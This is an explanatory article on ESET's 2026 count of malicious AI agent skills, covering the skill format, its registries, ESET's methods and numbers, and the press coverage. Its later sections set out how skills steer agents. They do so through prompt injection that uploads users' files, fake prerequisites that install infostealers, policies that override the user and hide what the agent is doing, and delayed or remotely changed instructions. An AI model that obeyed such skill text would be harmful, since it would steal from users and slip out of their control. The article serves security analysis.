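# ESET's July 2026 finding of malicious AI agent skills in open repositories

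## AI agent skills and the registries that distribute them

An AI agent skill is a small add-on that gives the agent instructions for one kind of task, such as editing PDF files or summarising videos. Anyone can write one, and public websites offer them for others to install. In July 2026, nine months after the skill format was introduced, the Slovak security company ESET reported in its *Threat Report H1 2026* that it had scanned nearly 900,000 skills and blocked more than 3,000 of them as malicious.

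An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) that carries out tasks by using tools, files, commands and online services. A person normally has to act on a chatbot's output, for example by sending an email it drafted, but an agent with access to the mailbox can send the email itself. ESET lists payments and running scripts among the other tasks that people now leave to agents. An agent may therefore act on a misleading instruction before anyone looks at it.

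Skills supply details that a language model's general training doesn't cover, such as how a particular office wants expense claims filed. In *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), Anthropic, the AI company that devised the format, compared writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee.

### What a skill contains

An office worker might write a skill called trip-expenses to turn scanned travel receipts into an expense claim. The skill is a folder, and Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in it, a text file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters covering what the skill does and when an agent should use it. The instructions follow, in ordinary language and any layout. The worker could instruct the agent to read every receipt, note the date and amount,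 ask the user about any that are too faded to read, and fill in the claim form. The folder might also hold optional files, such as a short script that converts currencies, a reference file with the office's spending categories and a blank claim form.

The format places few limits on what a skill can do. A skill can list pre-approved tools, but that field is experimental and support for it varies between agents. The specification's validation tool checks the header and naming rules, but not what the instructions would make an agent do.

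### From publication to use

The office worker can publish trip-expenses by uploading the folder to a registry, a site that lists or hosts skills for others to install. The worker can also put the folder in a public code repository (a project's folder of files on a service such as GitHub), and a registry can then link to it. ClawHub, one of the main registries, accepts both uploads and links and runs automated checks before a skill appears in its catalogue. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study with two authors from the foundation behind the agent software that ClawHub serves, describes this process.

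Installing a skill usually takes one typed command. Users of the agent software OpenClaw don't even need the command. According to the community list *Awesome OpenClaw Skills*, they can paste a link to the skill into the chat, and the assistant installs it in the background. Agents can also look for skills themselves. In *Skill-Composer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent search ClawHub for skills that would help chart sales figures from a spreadsheet, and it returned 11 different skills over three runs. Their own system leaves the whole choice to the agent, and they acknowledge that the system does not take security into account at any step.

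A skill may have no visible effect for a while after installation. When the agent next starts, it loads the name and description of trip-expenses, about 100 tokens (word fragments), alongside those of every other installed skill, but leaves the instructions on disk. If the user later asks for help with the costs of a trip to Lisbon, the agent matches the request to the description and reads the full SKILL.md into its context, the text the model is working from. It opens the categories file or the claim form only if the task requires them. The standard's maintainers call these three stages discovery, activation and execution on their website, Agent Skills. Loading in stages lets an agent keep many skills available without filling its context with their text.

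It also means that an agent chooses a skill based on a description written by the skill's author, before reading the instructions. The agent may never read the bundled code at all. In Anthropic's example of a skill for PDF files, its model Claude runs a script to extract form fields but never loads the script into its context.

The matching of skills to tasks is also unreliable. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill Roulette* that an agent may finish a task without opening the relevant skill, and they have planned 20,400 trials to measure how often agents open it. They cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which 64 of 600 skills had descriptions that failed to trigger their use. A skill can therefore sit on a computer for a long time before its instructions have any effect, and if someone tries it once and notices nothing wrong, the agent may not have opened it.

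Once the agent follows the instructions, it acts with its user's permissions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing a skill typically gives it full local user privileges, with minimal scrutiny or requests for confirmation. The task in trip-expenses needs only the receipts, but the agent can generally open anything else its user can, including saved passwords. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) stresses that identical skill text can carry different powers on different installations, because the settings of the program that runs the agent determine which tools are available and where they may run.

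### How the format spread

Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 for its programming agent Claude Code and its other Claude products. On 18 December it published the format as an open standard, so that a skill written for Claude would also work in other companies' agents. OpenAI had already adopted skills by then, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*. The developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". Its small size makes it easy to adopt. Lee and colleagues note that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and two open-source coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, all support the format and load skills in the same staged way. This portability also helps attackers, since one version of a harmful skill can work in all of these agents.

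OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI agent, went viral in early 2026 and seems to have spread the use of skills beyond programmers. In *How OpenClaw Learns New Things*, the journalist Rocket Drew describes it browsing ClawHub for skills for tasks ranging from summarising YouTube videos to using Google's cloud services. Xiong and Zhang counted 2,151 changes to OpenClaw's code in December 2025, 16,832 in May 2026 and 7,124 in June.

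ESET credits OpenClaw and Hermes Agent with popularising the move from chatbots to agents. According to Mythos, a personal website, Nous Research develops Hermes Agent, which uses the open skill format. *The Open Agent Skills Ecosystem*, a page on the registry skills.sh, lists Nous Research among its supported agents. It is hard to say how much Hermes Agent contributed to the growth in skills, but OpenClaw's contribution is easier to see because a registry grew up around it.

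### Registries that host and registries that link

That registry, ClawHub, keeps skill files on its own servers, so its operator can examine exactly what users will receive and can withdraw it. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ClawHub with skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, which list skills but leave the files in their authors' code repositories, mostly on GitHub. (ESET uses the word "repositories" for the registries themselves.) The operators of these two registries don't control the files, which may change or disappear after a skill is listed. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to download all the listed skills, 21,800 were no longer in the repositories, and 188 repositories had become private or required a login.

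Vercel, a company whose platform developers use to build and run web applications, operates skills.sh. The site opened on 20 January 2026, according to the blog Virtual Uncle. It launched with an installer that, according to Vercel, people had already used to put skills on more than a dozen agents, including OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot. According to *About skills.sh*, the registry lists every public skill distributed through this installer and ranks them by number of installations. Partner firms audit the listed skills, and Vercel excludes any that fail every audit. Vercel says it cannot guarantee the quality or security of every skill and encourages people to read the SKILL.md before installing. SkillsDirectory also links to skills, but its operators moderate submissions.

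On 9 March 2026, skills.sh was by far the largest of the three, with 86,800 skills. Researchers have followed ClawHub's growth most closely. A fourth registry, SkillsMP, indexes skills on GitHub and has since outgrown all three.

| Registry | Date (2026) | Size | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 7 February | 5,705 | *Awesome OpenClaw Skills* |
| ClawHub | 9 March | 18,412 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
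| ClawHub | 31 May | 67,453 | Koc and colleagues |
| ClawHub | 14 July | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | November | over 85,000 | Chen and colleagues |
| skills.sh | 9 March | 86,800 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| SkillsDirectory | 9 March | 36,109 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | January | 73,193 | Liu and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | November | over 4 million files | Chen and colleagues |

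The counting rules differ, so small gaps between these figures mean little. Xiong and Zhang put ClawHub at 65,175 listings on 22 June, below the May figure from Koc and colleagues. They also reconstructed a total of 33,399 for 20 March, eleven days after Holzbauer and colleagues had found 18,412. Growth could explain much of that jump, though probably not all of it, since 26,229 of the listings visible in June date from March.

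The SkillsMP figure is less reliable as a count of distinct skills, because it counts SKILL.md files and the same skill often exists in several places. After removing duplicates, Holzbauer and colleagues had 238,180 skills from GitHub and the three registries they studied. The number of listings also doesn't measure how often people install skills. Xiong and Zhang found that by June, half of ClawHub's listings had at most 515 downloads each, while the most downloaded tenth accounted for 47% of all downloads.

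### Browser extensions, npm packages and skills

ESET compares skills to browser extensions and npm packages (ready-made JavaScript code that programmers download from a public registry and build into their own software). The resemblance is close because in each case people install the work of strangers, which often relies on tools and services from other strangers, and an attacker who gains control at any point can reach everyone downstream.

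Liu and colleagues see two differences between agent skills and software such as browser extensions and npm packages. The first is that a skill has its user's privileges from the start, so an attacker does not need to bypass any barrier to get them. This distinguishes skills more from browser extensions, which the browser confines, than from npm packages, whose code also normally runs with the permissions of whoever starts it. The second and more important difference is that an attack through a skill can consist of plain language.

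*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises tables of data. Its last step tells the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The leak requires no malicious code, because the agent can already upload files. A similar instruction in trip-expenses would have the agent upload the receipts, along with any card details on them.

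Such an attack is called prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Often the attacker plants the text in a web page or an email that the agent was only meant to read. A skill works better for the attacker because the agent is supposed to follow its text. Koc and colleagues therefore consider research on malicious software packages necessary background but an insufficient model for skills.

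Most skills consist almost entirely of text. Holzbauer and colleagues found at least one script in 11.8% to 15.7% of the skills they took from skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub, and in 44.1% of those from ClawHub. Less than three months later, Koc and colleagues found code files in 10% of the ClawHub skills in their dataset. They counted files exported into a cleaned public release, which may explain some of the difference.

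Reading a skill's text does not always show whether it is harmful. A legitimate expense skill for an office that uses an online accounting service has to upload receipts, and its instructions might be nearly identical to those of a malicious skill. The difference would be where the files go and whether the author had told users about the upload.

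## What ESET scanned, how it sorted the skills and what it counted

ESET published its *Threat Report H1 2026* on 8 July 2026. The report covers December 2025 to May 2026, but its figures on skills begin in March. They appear in a four-page chapter, "Agentic AI skills: Small tools, big attack surface", where ESET gives a first and a last figure for each of three counts.

| Count | First figure (March 2026) | Last figure (May 2026) |
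|---|---|---|
| Unique skills scanned | 60,000 | almost 900,000 |
| Skills considered suspicious | around 10,000 | over 25,000 |
| Skills blocked as malicious | about 600 | over 3,000 |

ESET doesn't define the two verdicts in the chapter. The closest definitions are on *Is this AI skill safe to install?*, the web page of its free scanning tool. There, ESET calls a skill suspicious if it behaves in a risky way but ESET hasn't confirmed that it is malicious. The tool's most severe verdict is "not safe", which ESET says means that a skill may contain risky instructions, malicious code, phishing tactics or signs of tampering. "Blocked" presumably means that ESET's software refuses to let such a skill through. The 3,000 figure is a count of skills, not of attacks that ESET stopped. Any one of these skills may have been installed by thousands of people or by nobody.

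### What the rise from 60,000 to 900,000 measures

Some of the growth in scanned skills must have come from ESET working through skills that were already public, although ESET offers the growth as evidence that the number of skills in existence is rising sharply. The registries certainly grew in those months. But when ESET announced a €40 million investment in AI security on 19 May, it described the 60,000 as the publicly available skills it had observed at the beginning of the year, and that can't have been all of them. SkillsMP alone had more than 60,000 in January, and the collection that Holzbauer and colleagues built, most of it listed by early March, was about four times as large as ESET's.

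The number of malicious skills ESET found grew fivefold, but by then it had scanned fifteen times as many skills, so the growth doesn't show that attackers had sped up.

ESET also has not explained what it means by "unique", or how it decides that two skills are the same. In a blog post for businesses that was online by mid-April, ESET put its total at over 60,000 skills, of which 72% were new and the rest were updates. If ESET kept counting updates this way and the proportion held, 900,000 scans would correspond to roughly 650,000 different skills. An author who published ten slightly different versions of one malicious skill might also account for ten of the 3,000, though ESET may have removed such repeats.

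The figures in the text make more sense as a running total than as a daily rate, because ESET said in its May announcement that it had scanned nearly 800,000 unique skills "since March 2026". However, the caption of the chart next to the figures describes unique skills scanned per day, averaged over seven days, and ESET kept that wording in the Japanese edition.

ESET says the skills came from "popular repositories", its term for registries, but the chapter doesn't list them. ESET also attributes the counts to its telemetry, the data its security systems collect. It says on the report's web page that its threat statistics come from the detection systems in its products for computers, phones and cloud services. Other sources may include honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) and data from other security companies. The 900,000 may therefore be a mixture of skills that ESET collected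 from registries, skills that its customers' agents had installed, and skills that people submitted for checking. The source matters because a skill in a registry, unlike one on a customer's computer, may have no users.

The pace suggests ESET collected most of the skills in bulk. It had to add more than 9,000 a day on average to get from 60,000 to nearly 800,000 by 19 May, even if it started on 1 March.

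### How ESET sorted the skills

ESET says it first separates skills that appear benign from those that need deeper analysis. It then tags the individual files and scripts in each skill according to what they can do. Some tags mark ordinary abilities, such as communicating over the internet or changing files on disk. Others mark downloading third-party tools, accessing credentials such as passwords and keys, or obfuscation (writing code or text so that its purpose is hard to see).

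In the trip-expenses skill, the script that converts currencies might get one tag for fetching exchange rates from the internet and another for writing the results to a file. The SKILL.md might get a tag for running commands, because it tells the agent to start the script. The blank claim form would probably get none. Because each file is tagged separately, an analyst can see which part of a skill has which ability, which is useful when the instructions look harmless but the script doesn't.

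ESET points out that many of the tagged behaviours are not inherently malicious, since a legitimate skill may need to automate repetitive work or download a tool. It says the risk rises when certain abilities occur together, especially if the skill's purpose is unclear or the abilities include running commands, handling credentials or obfuscation. An expense skill that logs in to an online accounting service has to load a password. If it also runs commands from a script that nobody can read, the combination is much harder to explain, even though each ability can have an innocent use.

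ESET doesn't say which combinations lead to which verdict, at what point a person looks at a skill, or what makes a skill appear benign. A harmful skill that appeared benign would presumably miss the deeper analysis.

The chapter's examples don't make clear where ESET draws the line between its verdicts. ESET blocked a video-rating skill as malicious. The skill needs the user's key to Google's Gemini service, and the danger ESET describes is that its author could change the instructions and steal the key. ESET put a shopping skill with access to the user's payment methods in a "gray zone", although the danger is also that a later change could turn the skill against its user. ESET may have had more evidence against the video skill than it published. On the published evidence, the 3,000 include at least one skill that could become harmful but that nobody has shown to have done harm.

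### What the tag shares describe

ESET published the share of skills that had each of six tags. These shares add up to 195%, so many skills must have had more than one tag. The last column of the table gives a possible innocent use of each ability in trip-expenses.

| Ability | Share of the analysed set | Possible innocent use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs commands that the user did not start | 84% | Starting the currency converter |
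| Checks whether files exist on disk | 39% | Looking for the blank claim form |
| Downloads third-party tools | 31% | Fetching a program that reads scanned text |
| Uses obfuscation or other nontransparent techniques | 31% | Hard to justify in such a simple skill |
| Loads credentials from the system | 6% | Logging in to an accounting service |
| Injects code into scripts | 4% | Adding a new currency to the converter |

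These percentages, including the 84% of skills that run commands by themselves, are shares of the skills ESET selected for further analysis, not of all 900,000. ESET doesn't say how many it selected.

The missing size also makes the rarer tags hard to interpret. If the set contained only the suspicious and malicious skills, around 28,000 in all, then about 8,700 skills would have used obfuscation, and it would look like a warning sign. If ESET had instead selected 200,000 skills, 62,000 would have used it, and more than half of those would have received neither a suspicious nor a malicious verdict. Obfuscation would then look like a common habit among people who write acceptable skills.

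ESET's selection probably explains part of the 84%. Holzbauer and colleagues found that most published skills contain no scripts, although the comparison is rough because a skill can tell an agent to run commands without including a script. A skill that runs commands is an obvious candidate for a closer look, so if ESET chose skills partly for that reason, such skills would be overrepresented in its set.

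It also isn't clear how ESET turned tags on files into percentages of skills. The simplest rule would be to count a skill if any of its files has the tag. Skills with many files would then tend to collect more tags than skills with one file. ESET calls the six "selected tags", which implies that it used others whose shares it did not publish.

### The public AI Skills Checker

ESET offers a version of its scanning as a free tool, the AI Skills Checker, which doesn't require an account. A user pastes in the address of a skill on ClawHub, skills.sh, playbooks.com or another registry and gets a verdict before installing it. ESET launched the tool at the security conference RSAC 2026 and described it in a press release on 2 April.

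ESET says on the tool's web page that the tool reads the full skill file, including every command, script and setting, and looks for malicious instructions, hidden programs and excessive permissions. It also extracts every web address in the skill and checks each one against ESET's threat databases. The tool follows chains of downloads too, so if a doctored copy of trip-expenses fetched a small script that then fetched a second program, it would trace the chain to that program.

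The tool also simulates the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment, as part of a conversation with an AI agent because, ESET says, some risks emerge only during extended interactions. For example, a skill might handle the first few requests properly and only later instruct the agent to do something harmful, which a single short trial would not reveal.

CyberSecTools' *ESET AI Skills Checker*, an entry in a directory of security products, lists the four possible verdicts as safe, not safe because of the link, not safe because of the skill, and suspicious. "Safe" means only that the tool detected no signs of trouble. The entry's description of how the tool works differs from ESET's. According to the entry, the tool compares a skill's details, its publisher's reputation and hints about its dependencies with known signs of threats. The entry doesn't mention a sandbox. ESET presumably knows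 its own product better, but neither description shows how well the tool works.

ESET can rate a skill suspicious for several reasons, including limited provenance, unclear permissions, risky dependencies and instructions that a person should review. A skill might get this verdict partly because its author is unknown. If ESET used the same standard for the counts in its report, some of the 25,000 suspicious skills may have been included because information about them was missing rather than because of anything they do.

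ESET has not said whether it used the same standard or the same process. Some signs suggest a connection. The company says that the Checker shares technology with ESET's security products for company computers and with LiveGuard, its cloud-based sandbox service, and the chapter discusses some skills that the Checker had scanned. But the chapter's account of sorting and tagging includes no sandbox, and the Checker's web page has nothing about tags. Both may be partial descriptions of one system. ESET may also have inspected all 900,000 skills quickly and simulated only a few, since taking an agent through a long conversation for every skill would require a lot of computing. ESET has not published the number it ran in a sandbox.

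### ESET's other totals

ESET has given its totals in several places, and they don't all match.

| Where ESET gave the figures | Date | Scanned | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business blog | by mid-April 2026 | over 60,000 | thousands | hundreds |
| Investment announcement | 19 May 2026 | nearly 800,000 | about 25,000 | more than 3,000 |
| Consumer guide | undated | over 800,000 | over 25,000 | more than 2,500 |
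| *Threat Report H1 2026* | 8 July 2026 | almost 900,000 | over 25,000 | over 3,000 |

ESET's consumer guide to the safety of AI agents differs from the other sources. It gives slightly more scanned skills than the May announcement but fewer malicious ones, "more than 2,500" instead of more than 3,000. Both figures can be true, but someone who knew that the count had passed 3,000 would not normally write "more than 2,500". ESET doesn't explain the difference. The guide may have used an older count, or ESET may have withdrawn some verdicts after review and later added others. The gap of about 500 skills is small compared with the number scanned, but it is a sixth of the malicious total.

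In the guide, ESET also describes "suspicious" cases as those where a minor change could turn an agent malicious. That is narrower than the Checker's definition, which covers any risky behaviour that ESET hasn't confirmed as malicious.

The English texts do not make clear whether the malicious skills are included in the suspicious ones or additional to them, and two Romanian outlets interpret the figures differently. Income Magazine's *Experții în cybersecurity au analizat 800.000 de aptitudini ale AI* (2026), which draws on the consumer guide's figures, treats the roughly 2,500 malicious skills as a subset of the 25,000 suspicious ones. Ion (2026), in *Inteligența artificială schimbă fraudele online*, writes of 25,000 suspicious skills and "another" 3,000 or more that were malicious. ESET flagged about 25,000 skills in total on the first reading and about 28,000 on the second.

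ESET sells protection against the threat it is measuring, and it has used these figures in its marketing. They appeared at the top of the investment announcement, and the consumer guide presents them before recommending ESET's paid home security product. The free Checker's results pages promote the same product, according to CyberSecTools. ESET therefore has a reason to overcount malicious skills, but also a reason to be careful, because customers won't keep security software that blocks harmless skills they want to use. These incentives don't show whether the counts are accurate, and the most useful evidence would be a check by someone outside the company.

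### How the press reported the finding

ESET scanned skills, not agents, although Infosecurity Magazine headlined its 9 July report on the finding *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026). The difference matters in practice because someone with a sound agent from a reputable company can still install a harmful skill.

The headline also attributes the malicious skills to cybercriminals who put them there on purpose. ESET wrote more loosely that skills "can be abused – or even designed by an attacker", which also covers a skill whose author meant no harm. The article itself is more careful than its headline, noting that attackers can place skills in repositories hoping ordinary users will download them, or offer them openly to other attackers.

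That second possibility fits one group in ESET's malicious category, skills for breaking into company networks. Security teams use such tools to test their own defences, but criminals can also use them to attack others. Someone who installs one for an attack is not its victim, and its author may not have deceived anyone. ESET calls this group notable but doesn't give its size.

The headline has some basis, because ESET says in its consumer guide that some of the malicious skills were designed to download infostealers, malware that collects secrets such as passwords and payment details. Others contained hidden malware that would give attackers access to the user's system. Somebody must have planted both kinds deliberately. ESET has published no breakdown by purpose, so these skills may be most of the 3,000 or a small part of them.

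Other outlets differed in how closely they followed ESET's findings. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) stayed close to ESET's wording, and "capable" is accurate because the finding is about what skills could do. Lagonsin (2026), in *ESET warns of AI abuse & quishing surge in attacks*, wrote that threat actors had used the skills to access systems and extract data. ESET's chapter lists suspicious and malicious behaviours it observed in skills, but it doesn't describe an attack on any particular person or company. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) turned the counts into a rate of one malicious skill in 300, as if ESET had taken a representative sample.

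ESET may have encouraged the stronger readings. The announcement on its research site, WeLiveSecurity (2026), begins with the claim that attackers are making their operations more efficient, with AI playing a growing role. The next sentence gives the number of skills ESET analysed, so a journalist could easily take the skills to be tools that criminals were already using. Arabian Reseller's *ESET Report* (2026) has nearly the same passage, under a headline about AI accelerating the next wave of cyberattacks.

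In this chapter, ESET names no criminal group behind any of the skills. The most it reveals about any author is that one, whose skill was in the gray zone, spoke Chinese. It also gives no count of victims, although it reports how often its products detected other threats. The chapter on QR code phishing gives an average of 100,000 detections a month, and the chapter on Android malware gives a single detection of a program called PromptSpy. ESET could presumably also have counted how many customers' computers had a malicious skill on them.

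### What ESET did not publish

ESET didn't publish a list of the 3,000 blocked skills by name, address or digital fingerprint (a short code that identifies an exact file), so outsiders can't examine the skills to check the verdicts. They can submit individual links to the Checker, but it shows only ESET's current opinion of a skill, not whether that skill was among the 3,000. A list would also help people who had already installed one of these skills.

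The chapter doesn't break down the 3,000 by registry, so they might be spread evenly or come mostly from one site with weak controls. ESET also doesn't give the blocked skills' download counts or publication dates, or say whether it reported them to the registries. Without that information, readers can't tell how many of the skills could still be installed when the report came out.

ESET also published no error rates. If its systems wrongly blocked one in every thousand harmless skills, that would produce nearly 900 false alarms, or up to 30% of the malicious total. The number of harmful skills ESET missed is unknown too, so the true total could be higher or lower than 3,000.

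ESET says in its notes on the data that most charts in the report show trends rather than absolute numbers, because absolute numbers are easy to misinterpret, especially when readers compare them directly with other telemetry. ESET also excludes "potentially unsafe applications" from the report's statistics in general, but it doesn't say whether this affected the skills, some of which rely on hacking tools that defenders also use.

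ESET does not appear to have updated the count since. On 8 November 2026, Ion still gave ESET's figures as about 900,000 skills analysed, 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious.

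## What harmful skills do

A skill can do harm through the code it contains or through the instructions it gives the agent. For example, the currency converter in trip-expenses could contain code that also sends the user's saved passwords to the skill's author. The skill could also, without using any code, instruct the agent to upload the receipts to an outside address. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, calls these two methods code injection and prompt injection.

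### Code and instructions

For harmful code to work, the agent only has to start the script. The script then runs as an ordinary program with the user's permissions, even if the model would have objected to it. Agents often start scripts without reading them. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmful requests placed either in a bundled script or in the text of the SKILL.md. When a request could pass as legitimate, the attack succeeded 71.8% of the time through a script and 53.8% through text. For plainly harmful requests, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%.

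With harmful instructions, the agent does the damage itself. The model may notice that something is wrong, so the attacker has to make the request look like part of the job. Instructions are less reliable than code. Guo and colleagues had a language model write 3,757 malicious skills and ran each one in a sandbox. The attack worked in 94.5% of the skills that relied on code and 75.8% of those that relied on instructions, and the figure for instructions includes cases where the agent noticed the attack and refused. However, instructions leave fewer traces for security software to find.

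A skill can also split the harmful act between its text and its script, so neither looks fully malicious alone. In the same tests, 91.9% of these mixed attacks worked.

Real skills don't always fit one route. The most common trick that Guo and colleagues found in real skills is a fake prerequisite, where the skill claims to need another program that is actually malware. This trick relies on both the skill's text, which makes the false claim, and the malware, which does the damage. They use one such skill, which posed as a helper for Google Workspace, as their example of prompt injection, but they also write that prompt injection is nearly absent from the real skills they collected, most of which use the same trick. Their labels therefore understate how much written instructions contribute to ordinary malware attacks.

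### The five behaviours ESET lists

ESET lists five suspicious or malicious behaviours it observed in skills: stealing data, downloading and running malware, manipulating sensitive systems, overriding instructions and gradually changing how the agent behaves. It describes each in a few words and doesn't say how common they are. Other researchers have described skills that show how these behaviours work.

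To steal data, a skill needs to give the agent a destination and a plausible reason to send files there. The agent then finds and sends them. Schmotz and colleagues wrote a test skill for making presentations whose design advice included an instruction to back up every edited file to a central server. An agent that obeys sends the attacker a copy of each presentation and still gives the user a finished one, so the user loses confidential material without any sign of trouble. The attacker can keep using stolen passwords even after the user deletes the skill.

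A skill that delivers malware links to a program and presents it as a requirement. The agent then downloads and runs the program. The request doesn't look odd because many legitimate skills also need extra software. In May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two skills of this kind on ClawHub. Both were disguised as assistants for TradingView, a site where people follow financial markets, and required a setup step that installed an infostealer on the user's Mac.

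ESET found skills that download infostealers, which look for passwords and payment details as well as API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service). Deleting the skill doesn't remove a program it has already installed, so the losses can continue.

ESET doesn't explain what it means by manipulating sensitive systems. Its examples suggest it means company networks, where a skill would supply the method of attack and the agent would carry it out with the access it already has, so an administrator's agent could do far more damage than an ordinary employee's. The system can also be a single computer. Schmotz and colleagues wrote a test skill for Python programmers in which a supposed data-security rule had the agent lock the user's documents with a password that only the attacker would receive. Like ransomware, this leaves the user without the documents. Ning, Zhang and colleagues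 (2026), in *SkillHarm*, also tested skills that weakened the protection on files, damaged system settings or left behind a fault that kept disrupting the computer.

A skill that overrides the user's instructions usually does so for some other purpose, but the user loses control of the agent even before that purpose is served. The skill includes text presented as having more authority than the user, and the agent obeys it. Guo and colleagues found a real skill for building mobile apps that began with a mandatory policy, followed by the useful instructions. The policy limited the agent to one fixed reply, forbade explanations and told it to act only by running commands. A user whose agent followed this policy would see work getting done but have little idea what it was, and so little reason to stop it.

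ESET warns that a skill may also shape the agent's behaviour over many interactions, or wait until it has the access it needs. The agent behaves normally and gives good results at first, and by the time harm occurs, the user may no longer connect it with something installed weeks earlier. In TechCentral's *Hackers are hiding malware behind AI agents that antivirus cannot see* (2026), Sergey Lozhkin of the security company Kaspersky described two ways this can happen. Some skills look legitimate but read their instructions from the internet, so the author can change what the agent does without changing the installed file. Other attacks produce accurate results until the user trusts them or gets tired of checking.

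A skill can harm users without stealing files or installing malware. Unit 42 found one on ClawHub that advised people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on brokers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from a website, and its instructions required the agent always to use the referral links in the list. The publisher could change the list at any time to favour products that paid a higher commission. The agent did answer users' questions, but they received paid recommendations that looked like the agent's own judgement, and may have lost money by following them.

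### ESET's cases: malice, dual use and potential harm

Some skills, such as the fake TradingView assistants, harm their users as published. Dual-use skills do what they advertise, and whether they harm anyone depends on how people use them. Potentially harmful skills would do damage only if they or something around them changed. ESET's verdicts don't follow these distinctions closely.

ESET blocked the video-rating skill as malicious, but the harm is only potential, since its author would have to change the skill before it could steal the user's Gemini key. The skill reads the key from a settings file and uses it to have the video processed, and a skill for this task could hardly work without a key. ESET also objects that the author could run other jobs at the user's expense.

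Both objections apply to any skill that uses a key, including a version of trip-expenses that logs in to an accounting service. The altered instructions would also have to reach the user, for example through an update, and ESET doesn't say whether this skill updates itself. The research group Zenity Labs did find that attackers had cloned skills and later added code that steals credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Those attacks are a good reason to check updates to every skill that handles keys, but they aren't evidence against this one. Based on the reasoning ESET published, "suspicious" would have been the better verdict.

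The skills for breaking into company networks are harder to judge. They are built for red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. According to ESET, they direct the agent to attack Active Directory (the Microsoft service many companies use to manage accounts and permissions), list the data on a target system, steal credentials and gain lasting, highly privileged access. They rely on the well-known tools Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows computers, Impacket, which communicates with Windows network services, and BloodHound, which maps which accounts could give access to which systems. Authorised testers use all three, but ESET also often sees them in ransomware and infostealer attacks.

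The text of such a skill can't show whether the network's owner has agreed to the attack. Schmotz and colleagues studied the same problem with milder instructions, such as backing up files to a central server. In some runs they told the agent that company policy authorised the action, and in others that policy prohibited it. The skill's wording was identical in both cases, so only the policy determined whether the agent should obey. Averaged over three models, agents carried out the instructions 43.1% of the time when they were authorised and 26.1% of the time when they were prohibited. The agents took the policy into account, but they still sometimes did what it prohibited, and more often than not they failed to do what it authorised.

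ESET gives two reasons for treating red-teaming skills as malicious. The first is that an agent lets inexperienced attackers use these tools. This is a real concern because such attacks used to take expertise, but an agent also gives the same help to inexperienced testers who have permission. The second is that some of the skills contained techniques beyond the basic administration or educational use their authors claimed.

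A mismatch of that kind is better evidence, but it can mean different things. An author who calls a hacking kit "educational" may be protecting themselves, while every user understands what the kit is for. A skill that secretly attacked the user's own network would be malicious toward the user, but ESET doesn't report that. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that one set of tools went much further than advertised, which makes the deception sound more certain than it is. It also wrongly described Mimikatz as a remote access tool. Even if these skills don't target the person who installs them, blocking them makes sense on a home computer, where hardly anyone has a legitimate use for them.

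ESET puts the self-modifying skill, among others, in a "gray zone". The skill has a data file, which presumably preserves its changes between sessions, and a program for rewriting itself. It also accepts changes from outside. The aim may have been harmless, such as letting the skill learn a user's preferences. @IT's *2026年上半期の脅威総まとめ 90万件分析で見えた「危険なAIスキル」の正体* (2026), a Japanese summary of the report, lists this skill among the suspicious cases, which seems right. Nobody has shown that it did any harm, but checking it at installation is of little use when it may be different a week later.

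An experiment suggests that such changes can go wrong without further involvement from an attacker. *EVOMAL* (2026) tested six models in coding agents that write and save their own skills as they work. The researchers planted eight harmful skills in the agents' library, 3.4% of the total, and set the agents 153 software tasks. The agents copied the planted content into a new skill on 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks, depending on the model. By the end, the library held 4.9 to 9 times as many harmful skills as at the start, and nearly all of the new ones ran.

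Credit Claw, the shopping skill in the gray zone, lets an agent buy things through platforms such as Amazon and Shopify and connect to online business software. ESET points out that a harmful update, or a change in another component the skill depends on, could redirect purchases to an attacker. It reports no sign that this has happened, so the cautious verdict fits, but the harsher verdict on the video skill looks odd by comparison. A stolen Gemini key could cost the user some unexpected charges until they cancelled the key, whereas a compromised shopping skill would have direct access to their money.

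Unit 42 found a ClawHub skill that was malicious from the start. Its instructions had each user's agent send cryptocurrency to the publisher's wallet as part of a joint launch of a new coin. The publisher bought coins at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. Outside buyers could then mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand and push the price up, and the publisher could sell at a profit and leave those buyers with the losses.

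ESET describes a last group of skills as benign but problematic. These skills claim to be security scanners, but some use only basic techniques that ESET compares to 1990s antivirus tools. Others only look up files and web addresses in online services such as VirusTotal, which collects results from many antivirus programs. A lookup can help identify known threats but will miss a harmful skill that nobody has reported yet. The agent may still confidently call that skill "safe", and a user who was right to hesitate over a doctored copy of trip-expenses might then install it.

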